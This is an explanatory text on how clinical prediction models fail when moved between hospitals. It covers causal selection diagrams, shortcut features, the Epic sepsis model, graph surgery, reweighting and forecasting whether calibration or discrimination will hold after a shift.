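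The thesis also compared seven ways of handling treatments that change over time when developing a model. The choice changed the coefficients and predicted risks but had no noticeable effect on performance. This is reassuring if the model will be used for similarly treated patients, but such a comparison is little help in judging whether the model will work in a new population unless treatment differs between the development and test patients.

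### Marks on skin images and shortcut features

In a table of predictors, an analyst can at least see that a column contains prescriptions. An image can include traces of staff behaviour that nobody chose as a predictor. Butler and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses melanoma from photographs of skin lesions, with the biopsy result as the outcome. Clinicians often draw on the skin around lesions that worry them, and the marks appear in the photograph. Dermatologists differ in how readily they mark a lesion, so the marks need a shift node:

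disease → skin appearance → image

skin appearance → marks → image

S → marks

By the rules of d-separation, these marks add no information for a model that fully uses the lesion's appearance, provided that clinicians decide what to mark only from how the lesion looks and the photograph shows everything they saw. This reasoning can fail in at least three ways. Clinicians may mark lesions because of something the photograph does not show, such as how a lesion feels or what the patient told them. Sites may differ in whom they refer for biopsy as well as in how they mark, which Butler and colleagues include in their account. A model trained on a limited number of images may not have learned to use a lesion's appearance well, and a pen mark is much easier to learn.

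The stability test does not cover the third reason, because the test concerns the true P(Y | Z), not what a particular model has learned from a finite dataset. A diagram can show developers that an image contains an unstable cue, but they have to test the model to find out whether it uses that cue, for example by comparing its predictions for the same lesion with and without marks.

Machine-learning researchers call such cues shortcuts. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) describes shortcut learning as a model's use of features whose association with the outcome does not hold across settings, and sets out to characterise these features by their place in a causal structure. In a selection diagram, a feature fits this description if using it as a predictor leaves open a path between the outcome and a shift node. Aspirin, donepezil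 and the "tested" variable are all shortcuts in this sense, although they are ordinary clinical variables and do not look like artefacts.

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness* (2024) distinguishes two graphs for a shortcut variable V whose distribution shifts. In the first, V and the outcome share a common cause:

S → V ← common cause → outcome

In the second, V is itself a direct cause of the outcome:

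S → V → outcome

The frequency of the outcome stays the same in the first graph and changes in the second. Most of the machine-learning work that the paper cites assumes the first graph. In that graph, developers should stop the model from relying on V if they have not recorded the common cause. In the second, V blocks the only path from the shift node, so P(outcome | V) is stable and removing V would make the model worse, as with the APOE ε4 variant in the Alzheimer's example. Under the definition by Bellamy and colleagues, V would not be a shortcut in the second graph. Developers therefore need to find out why a suspicious feature predicts the outcome before they remove it.

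Ploddi and colleagues classify avoiding shortcuts as a method that depends on causal knowledge and needs no data from the target population. They classify comparing measurement errors as a method that does need such data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which sells electronic health record software, makes the commercial sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested in four US health systems. A University of Michigan team published the best-known test of the model's first version in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed two thirds of patients with sepsis.

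These figures document a failure, but not its cause. There is also good documentation of one feature of the model that a causal graph would flag. As the health news outlet STAT reported, its predictors included doctors' orders for antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and their habits vary:

sepsis → doctor's suspicion → antibiotic order ← S

An antibiotic order predicts sepsis well where doctors prescribe antibiotics selectively but poorly where they prescribe them widely. The order also comes after the doctor suspects sepsis, so a score that rises afterwards will look accurate in old records but alert the doctor to something already suspected. An evaluation that includes these later scores will therefore give a higher AUC than one that uses only scores from before the order.

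Antibiotic orders may explain the results in Michigan, but this is an inference, and several other explanations fit the same figures. The Michigan team may have counted sepsis differently from Epic, which would put a shift node on the outcome. The Michigan patients may have been more alike in their risk of sepsis than those in Epic's own tests, which would lower the AUC even if every predicted risk were correct. Hospitals may also differ in how often they measure vital signs and order blood tests, which would change how much information the model receives.

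The later test by Wong and colleagues does not settle the question. The second version did better, but each health system had tuned it on its own patients, and tuning can compensate for differences in prescribing, measurement or the frequency of sepsis. The systems still needed very different alert thresholds, so the same score does not mean the same thing everywhere, but the test does not show why. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to score the same hospital stays with and without antibiotic orders, use only scores from before the doctor's first action, and count sepsis under each definition in turn.

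## Choosing what to do about an unstable predictor

Suppose developers find that one of their best predictors is unstable, as antibiotic orders probably are in a sepsis model. Their options depend first on what they know about the target hospital. Often they know nothing about it, because they are building the model for hospitals that have not yet bought it. In that case, they can drop the predictor (graph pruning), keep it but remove the process that makes it unstable (graph surgery), or replace it with an estimate of the value it would have had without the unstable influence (a counterfactual version).

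If the target hospital can supply patient records but not yet outcomes, developers can reweight their own patients to resemble the hospital's. If it can supply the frequency of the disease, they can correct the model for that frequency. If it can supply outcomes as well as records, developers can recalibrate or refit the model. Developers who have some say over the hospital's practice can also ask it to measure a predictor the way they did.

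The right choice also depends on where the shift node points. The table assumes that there is only one.

| Shift node points to | No data from the target | Records without outcomes, or summary figures | Records with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded cause (APOE ε4) | Keep the cause in the model | Reweight, if the target's typical patients are scarce in the source | Check the model |
| The outcome (Alzheimer's, predicted from tau) | Use surgery to rank patients | Correct for the outcome's frequency | Adjust the intercept |
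| A predictor that shares a hidden cause with the outcome (aspirin) | Prune or use surgery | Correct for the outcome's frequency at each level of the predictor | Refit |
| A recorded value (BMI) | Drop it, or agree on one way of measuring | Compare paired readings and convert | Refit |

### Dropping the predictor

To prune, the analyst uses the d-separation test to find a stable set of predictors, then fits an ordinary model using only those predictors. The analyst can always estimate this model from source data, which is not always possible with surgery or counterfactuals.

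It is easy to prune too few predictors or too many. Dropping aspirin from the lung cancer model, for example, leaves chest pain unstable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) gives an example of pruning too much, with four predictors, two of which cause the outcome. A model that uses only the causes has a mean squared error of 1 in the target population. Adding a predictor whose own process does not shift halves the error to 0.5, however large the shift is.

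A photograph has no column to delete, but developers can edit an unstable cue out of the image. For the melanoma model, Butler and colleagues suggest using software to paint over the pen marks in the training images, so that the model has to learn from the lesion.

In the lung cancer example, pruning leaves no predictors, so the model gives every patient a risk of 20%. Graph surgery does better because it keeps the parts of the example that do not vary across populations.

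### Graph surgery

Write K for smoking, T for lung cancer, A for aspirin and C for chest pain. The joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A)

Only P(A | K), the prescribing habit, differs between hospitals. Surgery deletes that factor and keeps the other three. Nobody recorded smoking, so the analyst adds up over smokers and non-smokers, which turns the first two factors into P(T):

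P(T, C | do(A)) = P(T) · P(C | T, A)

The notation do(A) comes from Pearl's work on causality and means setting aspirin to a value directly, regardless of what a doctor would have prescribed. This removes every arrow into aspirin in the graph, including the one from the shift node. The analyst doesn't change any patient's treatment, but calculates each patient's risk as if smoking had not influenced whether they took aspirin.

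Subbaswamy and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for any graph:

1. List the mutable variables, which are the recorded variables that a shift node points to. If a shift node points to a hidden variable, that variable's recorded children become mutable instead.
2. Replace each hidden common cause with a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects, here aspirin ↔ lung cancer.
3. For every subset Z of the other predictors, write down the probability of the outcome given Z and do(mutable variables).
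4. Check whether each of these probabilities is identifiable, which means that the graph and the recorded data together determine it uniquely. An existing method, the ID algorithm, either returns a formula in ordinary probabilities or reports that none exists.
5. Estimate each formula, with any statistical method, and keep the one with the lowest error on source data held back from fitting.

In the lung cancer example, aspirin is the only mutable variable and chest pain the only other predictor, so there are two subsets to try, one with pain and one without. Both are identifiable, and the one with pain predicts better.

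The numbers come from the earlier table of pain frequencies. For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, P(T) · P(C | T, A) is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 if the patient has cancer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if not, so the risk is 50%. For a patient with pain who does not take aspirin, both products are 0.16, so the risk is again 50%. The risks are equal because aspirin halves the frequency of pain both in patients with cancer and in those without it.

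| Patient | Surgery | True risk, hospital 1 | True risk, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, aspirin | 50% | 58% | 39% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| No pain, aspirin | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| No pain, no aspirin | 6% | 4% | 8% |

Developers would get the same surgery column from either hospital's data, so the estimate is stable. It would be exactly right in a hospital that prescribed aspirin equally often to smokers and non-smokers, but it is not exact in either of these two. A conventional model trained in hospital 1 is exact there, but for patients with pain in hospital 2 it is off by 19 percentage points, while the surgery estimate is off by 8 to 11. The surgery estimate is closer for patients with pain as a group, 47% of whom have cancer in hospital 1 and 53% in hospital 2.

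### When surgery fails, and when it succeeds without a stable set

Surgery cannot help with the earlier example of stomach bleeding, where aspirin causes bleeding and smoking is again a hidden common cause. In hospital 1, the risk of bleeding was 10.4% for patients on aspirin and 2.8% for the others, because aspirin doubled each patient's risk and smoking tripled it. The same two figures would arise if aspirin had no effect and the risk was 12.9% for smokers and 0.3% for non-smokers. If the whole hospital took aspirin, 8% of patients would bleed in the first case and 6.6% in the second. No amount of data on aspirin and bleeding from hospital 1 could distinguish the two cases, so the risk under do(aspirin) is not identifiable and the procedure returns failure.

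Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound, meaning that any formula it returns is stable, and complete, meaning that if it fails, no stable surgery formula exists. When it fails, other remedies may still work, such as counterfactual versions of a predictor or data from the target population.

They also prove that surgery works whenever pruning does, and sometimes when pruning finds nothing. An example is a graph in which doctors choose the dose of a drug, the dose sets the level of the drug in the blood, and only that level affects the outcome. The unrecorded severity of the illness affects both the dose and the outcome:

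S → dose → blood level → outcome

dose ← severity → outcome

No set of predictors is stable here. Using neither predictor leaves the top path open, and using either of them opens the path through severity. Surgery gives a stable formula:

P(outcome | blood level, do(dose)) = Σ_d P(outcome | blood level, dose = d) · P(dose = d)

The analyst finds the risk at a given blood level separately for patients on each dose, then averages these risks, weighting each by how common that dose is in the source. This average does not depend on the hospital's prescribing habits, even though the separate risks and the dose frequencies do, because it equals the average risk over all degrees of severity. In graphs like this one, with a continuous outcome, no other predictor built from the recorded variables has a lower worst-case mean squared error.

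That guarantee does not extend to every graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that surgery is optimal among stable predictors, but the final step of their procedure compares the candidates on source data. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives an example in which choosing by source error returns a predictor with a worst-case mean squared error of 3/4, when the stable blanket would have achieved 2/3. Stable predictors can have different errors in the target population, so the one with the lowest source error may not be the best one there.

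If the shift node points to the outcome itself, pruning always fails, but surgery may still work if the analyst also removes the arrows into the outcome. This deletes P(T) from the formula and leaves P(C | T, A). In the lung cancer example, a patient with pain then gets a score of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, with or without aspirin. That would be the patient's risk if half of all patients had cancer. It is far too high as a risk estimate for either hospital, but it is a stable measure of how strongly the symptoms indicate cancer. A hospital that knows its own cancer frequency can convert the score into a risk. At a frequency of 20%, the score of 80% becomes a risk of 50%, the same as before.

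### Counterfactual versions of a predictor

In Subbaswamy and Saria's meningitis model, pruning deletes beta blockers and then blood pressure. Their method, counterfactual normalisation, then adds back an adjusted blood pressure, which estimates what the reading would have been without the drug. If beta blockers lower blood pressure by 15 units, a patient on the drug with a reading of 95 gets an adjusted value of 110. The adjusted value still reflects meningitis but no longer depends on who receives the drug.

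To make the adjustment, developers have to know the form of the equation for blood pressure. Subbaswamy and Saria assume that the effects of different causes add up, so that the drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount whether or not the patient has meningitis. Surgery does not need this assumption. In the aspirin example, developers cannot make the adjustment for individual patients, because nobody can tell which patients without pain would have had pain if they had not taken aspirin.

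Counterfactuals can be more precise than the other two remedies, conditioning and surgery. In their paper on the hierarchy of stable distributions, Subbaswamy and colleagues rank the three by how much of the graph each one removes. Conditioning can only block whole paths, surgery removes every arrow into a variable, and a counterfactual can remove a single arrow. If only one of the influences on a variable is unstable, surgery also discards information from the stable ones.

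Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on two simulated hospitals where a chronic condition had opposite associations with the disease. A conventional model had an AUC of 0.95 in the first hospital and 0.80 in the second. The model with the adjusted reading scored 0.96 and 0.97. Adding the raw variables to that model lowered its AUC in the second hospital to 0.92. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the adjusted readings, the model that also used the raw variables did better in the second hospital than the one that used only the adjusted reading.

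They also used records of 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects the blood. The predictors included a clotting measurement, and the adjusted model removed the effects of treatments, other illnesses and age. To create a shift, they discarded about 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. They compared models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the patients a model flags really have the disease. Random guessing would score about 0.014 on the undistorted data. On data distorted in the same way as the training set, the conventional model scored 0.45 and the adjusted model 0.38. On undistorted data, the conventional model scored 0.24 and the adjusted model 0.30. The researchers knew where the shift entered the graph because they had created it, whereas developers usually have to guess.

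### When the target can supply records without outcomes

Importance weighting gives each source patient the weight P*(x) / P(x), where P*(x) and P(x) are the frequencies of the patient's predictor values in the target and in the source. This is the right remedy if only the mix of patients differs. It does not help with the aspirin problem if the weights use only aspirin and pain, because all patients in hospital 1 with pain and aspirin would get the same weight, and 58% of them would still have cancer.

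Weighting works if the developers can weight by the reason for prescribing. Suppose hospital 1 recorded smoking in its training data and gave aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, while hospital 2 reports giving it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers. Among patients on aspirin, the developers give smokers a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and non-smokers a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Among patients not on aspirin, smokers get 4 and non-smokers get 0.25. The weighted data look like hospital 2's, and a model fitted to them gives the correct 39% for patients with pain who take aspirin. Butler and colleagues suggest reweighting to keep donepezil in the dementia model, but this would be difficult because doctors prescribe it in response to neurodegeneration, which nobody recorded.

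Even without any record of smoking, hospital 2's records of aspirin and pain are enough to correct the lung cancer model. Among its patients on aspirin, 14.2% have pain. In every hospital, aspirin users have pain 40% of the time if they have cancer and 10% of the time if they do not. The share with cancer, x, must therefore satisfy

0.4x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.142

which gives x = 14%. Bayes' rule then gives a risk of 39% for a patient with pain, which is correct. Among patients not taking aspirin, 35.6% have pain, so 26% have cancer, and a patient with pain has a risk of 58%, also correct. The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If hospital 2 overcounted pain by one percentage point among patients on aspirin, the estimated share with cancer would rise by more than three points.

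This is a version of the standard correction for outcome frequency, applied to each aspirin group separately. In its usual form, the analyst multiplies a patient's odds by a single number:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in target) / (odds of disease in source)

In the Alzheimer's example, a person with high tau had a 50% risk where 20% of people had the disease. Where only 12% have it, the formula correctly gives 35%. But the correction is wrong if the disease is rarer because one of the predictors is rarer. When the shift node pointed to the APOE ε4 variant, the frequency of Alzheimer's also fell from 20% to 12%, but a carrier's risk stayed at 30%. The correction would lower it to 19%. The developers would have the same summary figures in both cases, so they would need the diagram to decide whether to use the correction.

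If the shift node points to the sampling node, the weights must undo the selection. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts readmission for heart failure, trained at a specialist hospital with strict admission criteria and used in a community hospital. Heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the population, but both lead to admission, so asthma seems to protect against readmission. Butler and colleagues weight each patient by 1 / P(admission | asthma, heart failure), which requires data on people who were not admitted. Developers without such data might instead build in the knowledge that the two conditions are unrelated in the population.

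### When the target can supply outcomes or change its practice

If developers have outcome data from the target population, they can compare predicted and observed risks there. Recalibration changes a model's intercept, or its intercept and slope, but keeps patients in the same order of risk. This is enough after a change in disease frequency, but not for the conventional lung cancer model. That model predicts a higher risk for patients with pain if they take aspirin, whereas in hospital 2 their risk is lower. A new intercept and slope would not put these patients in the right order unless the slope became negative, so the developers would have to refit the aspirin coefficient. Whether to recalibrate every model by default depends on which performance measures the developers expect to remain stable.

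A hospital can also let a model keep learning after deployment. Butler and colleagues distinguish such adaptive solutions from fixed models. They point out that updating takes time and computing power and may conflict with privacy law, since a retrained model can memorise personal information.

Some differences between populations are easier to remove than to model. Matching the measurements, as in the sepsis example where the monitors disagreed, can keep a predictor that would otherwise have to be dropped. This approach does not work for prescribing habits, because doctors should not change how they prescribe just to make a model work.

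### How surgery performed in tests

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the lung cancer graph with continuous variables, linear equations and normally distributed noise, and varied how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. They compared surgery with ordinary regression on aspirin and pain, and with an automatic pruning method that looks for a stable set of predictors by comparing several training environments. Regression and pruning used data from ten environments with 1,000 examples each, while surgery used only one of these environments. The researchers tested all three methods in 100 new environments and repeated the experiment 500 times.

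Ordinary regression had the lowest error close to the training environments, but its error grew rapidly further away. Surgery's error barely changed. The pruning method should have chosen the empty set, but in 70% of the runs it kept every predictor and so behaved like ordinary regression. The test environments were extreme, with the strength of smoking's effect ranging from −100 to 100. In training, it came from a standard normal distribution, so it was almost always between −3 and 3. Real prescribing habits are unlikely to differ that much, so the simulation shows how each method behaves under large shifts but is little evidence of how often such shifts occur.

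In a second simulation, the effect of smoking on cancer varied, so the shift node pointed to the outcome. Ordinary regression again did best near the training environments, but only surgery was consistently stable.

The researchers then tried real data, 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals and the weather. They ran eight tests, one for each season of two years, training on the other three seasons of that year and predicting rentals in the one left out. The true graph is unknown, so they assumed that the processes generating temperature, humidity and wind varied with the season, and that these variables shared hidden causes with rentals. They also included anchor regression, a method that protects against shifts up to a size the analyst chooses in advance.

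Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. Anchor regression was best or tied for best in the other five. Averaged over the eight tests, the mean squared error was 33.5 for anchor regression, 33.9 for ordinary regression, 34.7 for surgery and 38.3 for pruning. Surgery also had the largest single error of any method, 54.8 in the third season of the second year, where ordinary regression had 47.7. Stable methods like surgery are meant to prevent this kind of failure. The assumed graph may have been wrong, or the linear equations may have fitted badly, but developers using surgery on a clinical problem would face the same risks.

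### Average performance against the worst case

A stable model leaves out information that is useful wherever the target resembles the source. In the lung cancer example, the resulting loss of accuracy is small for surgery and large for pruning. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer).

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
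|---|---|---|
| Conventional model from hospital 1 (pain and aspirin) | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| Surgery | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| Pruning (20% for everyone) | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Surgery does slightly worse than the conventional model in hospital 1 and better in hospital 2, where the difference is larger. Pruning does worse than the conventional model in both hospitals. This is true even though the conventional model ranks hospital 2's patients with pain in the wrong order, because pain is still a strong sign of cancer there.

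*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. If some causes of the outcome are unrecorded, a model restricted to stable predictors can lose associations that would have held in the target, and it then often does worse than an ordinary model. A stable model's error can also change between populations. Surgery, for example, makes the same predictions in both hospitals, but its error is lower in hospital 2. *GRIT* (2025) divides a model's error in a new population into its error in the source, the effect of a different mix of stable predictors, and the effect of the unstable associations, and stability removes only the last of these.

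In their hierarchy paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues study how large a shift has to be before a stable model does better than an unstable one. For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that a stable model's error is the same in every environment. In their example, the unstable model has a lower error in environments near the training one, but its error rises rapidly outside that range. They drew 1,000 possible environments from a normal distribution centred on the training environment and measured each model's regret, the difference between its error and that of the best possible model in that environment. The unstable arrow had a strength of 5 in training. The unstable model had the lower average regret as long as the standard deviation of that strength across environments was below about 3.1, but its worst error was higher than the stable model's at every standard deviation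 they tried.

Random forests, a more flexible method, gave a similar result on the bicycle data. This time the researchers trained on one season and tested on the other three. The unstable model used all the weather variables, while the stable one used only humidity and wind speed. In the new seasons, the unstable model had a lower average error, 51 against 58, but its errors covered a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model. The researchers chose the stable predictors using data from all four seasons, which developers could not do for a hospital they had never seen.

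Whether to keep an unstable predictor depends on how much the target population may differ from the training population and how much harm a failure would do. A group of hospitals with shared prescribing guidelines might reasonably keep one. A company selling a sepsis alert to hospitals it knows little about has more reason to give up some average accuracy for stability.

### Putting a limit on the error

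*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to calculate the highest error an unstable model could have in the target population, given the source data and the selection diagram. The method considers every causal model that reproduces the source data and is consistent with the diagram, and finds the one in which the predictions have the highest error. This limit is tight, so developers cannot lower it without further data or assumptions. For problems with many variables, the method uses neural networks to search for the worst case.

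One of their examples has ten causes of a yes-or-no outcome, a variable W that shares a hidden cause with the outcome, and an effect Z. The processes that produce the causes and W vary between populations. The table gives the error rates of three models.

| Predictors used | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effect Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

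The model that uses W has a worst-case error of 90%, while the other two models stay close to their source performance in every target population the diagram allows. The best choice is the model that uses the effect Z, even though its source error is higher than that of the model with W. A rule of using only causes would have excluded Z.

The researchers also use the calculation to train models. Their algorithm finds the worst target for the current model, generates data from that target, and retrains the model to do well on all the data generated so far. It repeats these steps until the worst-case error stops rising. In the example, it arrives at the model that uses only Z, which has a worst-case error of 5%.

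Jalaldoust and colleagues tested the same algorithm on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell high digits from low ones. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other, but the diagram allowed this to change. An ordinary model had a worst-case error of about 95%. Two methods designed for shifts had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, which is still worse than guessing. The new algorithm's was 25%, the best possible for this task. Jalaldoust and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair because only their algorithm had the diagram. If the diagram is wrong, the limit on worst-case error may be wrong too.

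We can work out the lung cancer example by hand if we take the smoking figures as known. Prescribing habits change only how many smokers and non-smokers take aspirin, so each model's error is highest under one of four extreme policies: aspirin for everyone, for no one, for all smokers only, or for all non-smokers only. The conventional model does worst when everyone takes aspirin, with a mean squared error of 0.146, compared with 0.143 for the surgery model under the same policy. The conventional model's worst-case error is still lower than the 0.160 of the model without predictors, so by this measure a developer who could not use surgery would do better to keep the unstable predictors than to drop them.

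### Partial penalties

Another compromise is to discourage a model from using suspect predictors without forbidding it. In *Adaptive-CaRe*, Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026) first run an algorithm that searches the training data for likely causes of the outcome, or variables that share a hidden cause with it. They then train the model with a penalty that grows with its reliance on any other predictor. A setting called the regularisation strength controls the size of the penalty.

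They tested the penalty on simulated data that included two causes of the outcome, an effect of the outcome, and a misleading variable that predicted the outcome in training but was pure noise in testing. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. The penalty lowered a neural network's score on the training data from 0.99 to 0.89, and the score on the test data was 0.81 with or without it. The penalty made the network depend less on the misleading variable but did not improve its predictions.

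Penalising everything except causes can also discourage a network from using a reliable predictor, as it did in the simulated data. The effect of the outcome had the same relation to the outcome in training and testing, and its values differed enough between the two outcome groups to classify about 98% of cases correctly on their own. An analyst with the correct selection diagram would have kept this variable and removed only the misleading one.

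The researchers also predicted high blood pressure in 100 simulated patients from a standard test network for patient monitoring. The F1 score was 0.56 with a strong penalty and 0.67 with a weak one, compared with 0.70 for a network with ordinary safeguards against overfitting. The training and test patients came from the same population, so the experiment could measure how much the penalty lowered performance there, but not how much it might improve performance after a shift.

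Developers still have to choose the penalty's strength. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) uses two differing training environments and chooses the strength by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the checks still use the environments the developers already have. If the target population differs from these environments much more than they differ from each other, the chosen penalty will probably be too weak.

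## Forecasting which performance measures will hold

Whichever remedy developers choose, they want to know how well the model will perform in the target population. The forecast can differ for calibration and discrimination, the two main measures of performance, because they depend on different probabilities. Calibration depends on P(Y | X), while discrimination depends on P(X | Y), the distribution of predictor values among people with the outcome and among people without it. A difference between populations can change one of these probabilities without changing the other.

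*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2025) uses this fact to forecast performance from the direction of the arrow between predictors and outcome. Case-mix is the make-up of a patient population. The paper defines a shift in case-mix as a change in the distribution of the cause, while the process that turns the cause into its effect stays the same.

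If a model predicts an outcome from its causes, as prognostic models often do, the shift between populations is in the predictors, so the model keeps its calibration but usually not its AUC. If a model predicts a cause from its effects, as diagnostic models often do, the shift is in the outcome, so the model keeps its AUC but not its calibration. If the predictor and outcome are related only through a shared cause, and that cause shifts, both calibration and AUC may change.

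### Two short proofs

For prediction from causes, let f(x) be the risk that the model predicts for a patient with predictor values x. The model's error at x is

|f(x) − P(Y=1 | x)|

Suppose this error is zero for every x in the source population. The shift changes how many patients have each x but not P(Y=1 | x), so the error is still zero for every x, and the average error in the target is also zero.

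For prediction from effects, choose any threshold t and let the model flag everyone with a predicted risk above it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag:

sensitivity = P(f(X) > t | Y=1)

specificity = P(f(X) ≤ t | Y=0)

Sensitivity and specificity depend only on the model f, which is fixed, and on P(X | Y), which does not shift, so they are the same in both populations at every threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the threshold varies, so the area under it is also the same.

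These proofs extend to any selection diagram. Calibration holds if the predictors pass the stability test. The AUC holds if P(X | Y) is the same in both populations, so the analyst checks whether the outcome d-separates the predictors from every shift node.

### Worked examples

If a test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and 10% of people have the disease, then of every 1,000 people, 80 with the disease and 90 without it test positive. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 80/170, or 0.47. If 40% of people have the disease, 320 with it and 60 without it test positive, and the positive predictive value is 0.84. The AUC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 in both populations. A model developed in the first population would predict a risk of 47% after a positive result and 2% after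 a negative one. In the second population, its average prediction would be 19%, less than half the true frequency.

Suppose a risk factor causes a disease, and the risk is 30% for people with the factor and 10% for people without it. If 20% of people have the factor, then of every 1,000 people, 60 of the 200 with it and 80 of the 800 without it get the disease. Used as a test, the factor has a sensitivity of 60/140, or 0.43, and a specificity of 720/860, or 0.84. If 60% of people have the factor, the risks of 30% and 10% are still correct, but the sensitivity rises to 180/220, or 0.82, and the specificity falls to 360/780, or 0.46.

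The AUC hardly changes in this example, from 0.63 to 0.64, because sensitivity rises about as much as specificity falls. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that the AUC can stay constant by coincidence. The AUC does fall if the factor becomes rare, reaching 0.52 when only 2% of people have it, because nearly everyone then has the same risk.

Van Amsterdam also simulated both kinds of model in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In the prognostic simulation, patients' true risks average 9% in screening and 33% in the other two settings, but they vary less in the hospital than in general practice. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an AUC of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. In the diagnostic simulation, the disease affects 20% of patients in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in the hospital. The predictor averages 0 in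 healthy people and 1 in sick people, with a variance of 1 in each group, so the AUC is 0.76 in all three settings. But a patient with a reading of 0.5 has a 20% chance of having the disease in screening and a 50% chance in the hospital.

### Conditions for the forecast

The first proof requires the model to be right at every predictor value, which is stricter than the usual definition of calibration. Suppose a model ignores the risk factor and gives everyone a risk of 14%, the average when 20% of people have the factor. By the usual definition it is perfectly calibrated, since 14% of the people with a predicted risk of 14% get the disease. In a population where 60% of people have the factor, 22% get the disease, but the model still predicts 14%. A model that overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others can also lose calibration if the proportions of those patients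 change.

The source population must also cover the target population's range of predictor values. A model developed on people aged 40 to 70 can be accurate throughout that range but wrong at 85.

Finally, causes that the model leaves out must not shift. Suppose a better treatment halves every patient's risk, so that people with the factor now have a 15% risk and people without it a 5% risk. The model would predict twice the true risk, although the AUC would barely change. The table compares this example with the earlier ones. The model was perfectly calibrated before each change.

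| Change in the population | Average predicted risk after | True frequency after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease rises from 10% to 40% (predicted from a test) | 19% | 40% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Risk factor rises from 20% to 60% | 22% | 22% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Risk factor falls from 20% to 2% | 10% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Treatment halves every risk | 14% | 7% | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The model in the last row is prognostic, but it follows the pattern that van Amsterdam forecasts for diagnostic models. The pattern depends on where the shift enters the graph, which the labels "prognostic" and "diagnostic" indicate only roughly.

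For diagnostic models, the disease must also present in the same way in both populations. In the earlier example, a symptom twice as common in late disease as in early disease has an AUC of 0.75 in the community and 0.85 in a hospital that sees only late cases. Van Amsterdam notes that systematic reviews find sensitivity and specificity vary with disease frequency, which researchers call the spectrum effect. Many diagnostic models also include causes of the disease, such as age.

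Van Amsterdam therefore suggests that developers use either only causes or only effects as predictors where possible. This is stricter than necessary for calibration. The earlier Alzheimer's model that combines the APOE ε4 variant with tau stays calibrated when the share of carriers falls from half to a tenth, and its AUC falls only from 0.85 to 0.83.

Van Amsterdam also argues that a model is more convincingly robust if one measure stays the same across populations while the other changes than if both stay the same, because stability in both shows that the populations were not meaningfully different. But both measures can be stable even when the populations differ. In the second row of the table, both stay almost the same although the risk factor has become three times as common. Developers would do better to check for differences between populations by comparing the distributions of predicted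 risks directly.

A stable AUC with poor calibration can also mislead, by suggesting that a model is sound and needs only a new intercept. In the lung cancer example, the conventional model from hospital 1 has an AUC of 0.77 there and 0.76 in hospital 2, where it is poorly calibrated. A new intercept would not be enough, because the model also puts hospital 2's patients with pain in the wrong order.

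### Evidence from cardiovascular models

To test the forecast on real models, van Amsterdam reused data from Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, a review that collected 2,030 tests of published models on new patients. The registry behind it held 1,382 models, and researchers had tested only 42% of them in this way. Van Amsterdam kept the 1,170 validations, covering 342 models, that reported enough information, and calculated the relative change in AUC:

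δ = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

For example, a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 gives a δ of −20%. If every diagnostic model predicted purely from effects and nothing else changed, δ would be zero for all of them, apart from chance. For real models, the forecast is only that δ should vary less among diagnostic models than among prognostic ones. The variance of δ was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1), so its standard deviation was nearly three times as large.

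This agrees with the forecast, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models. The comparison used an F-test, which assumes independent, normally distributed values, but many validations in the review tested the same model. Researchers had tested one version of EuroSCORE 94 times, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90.

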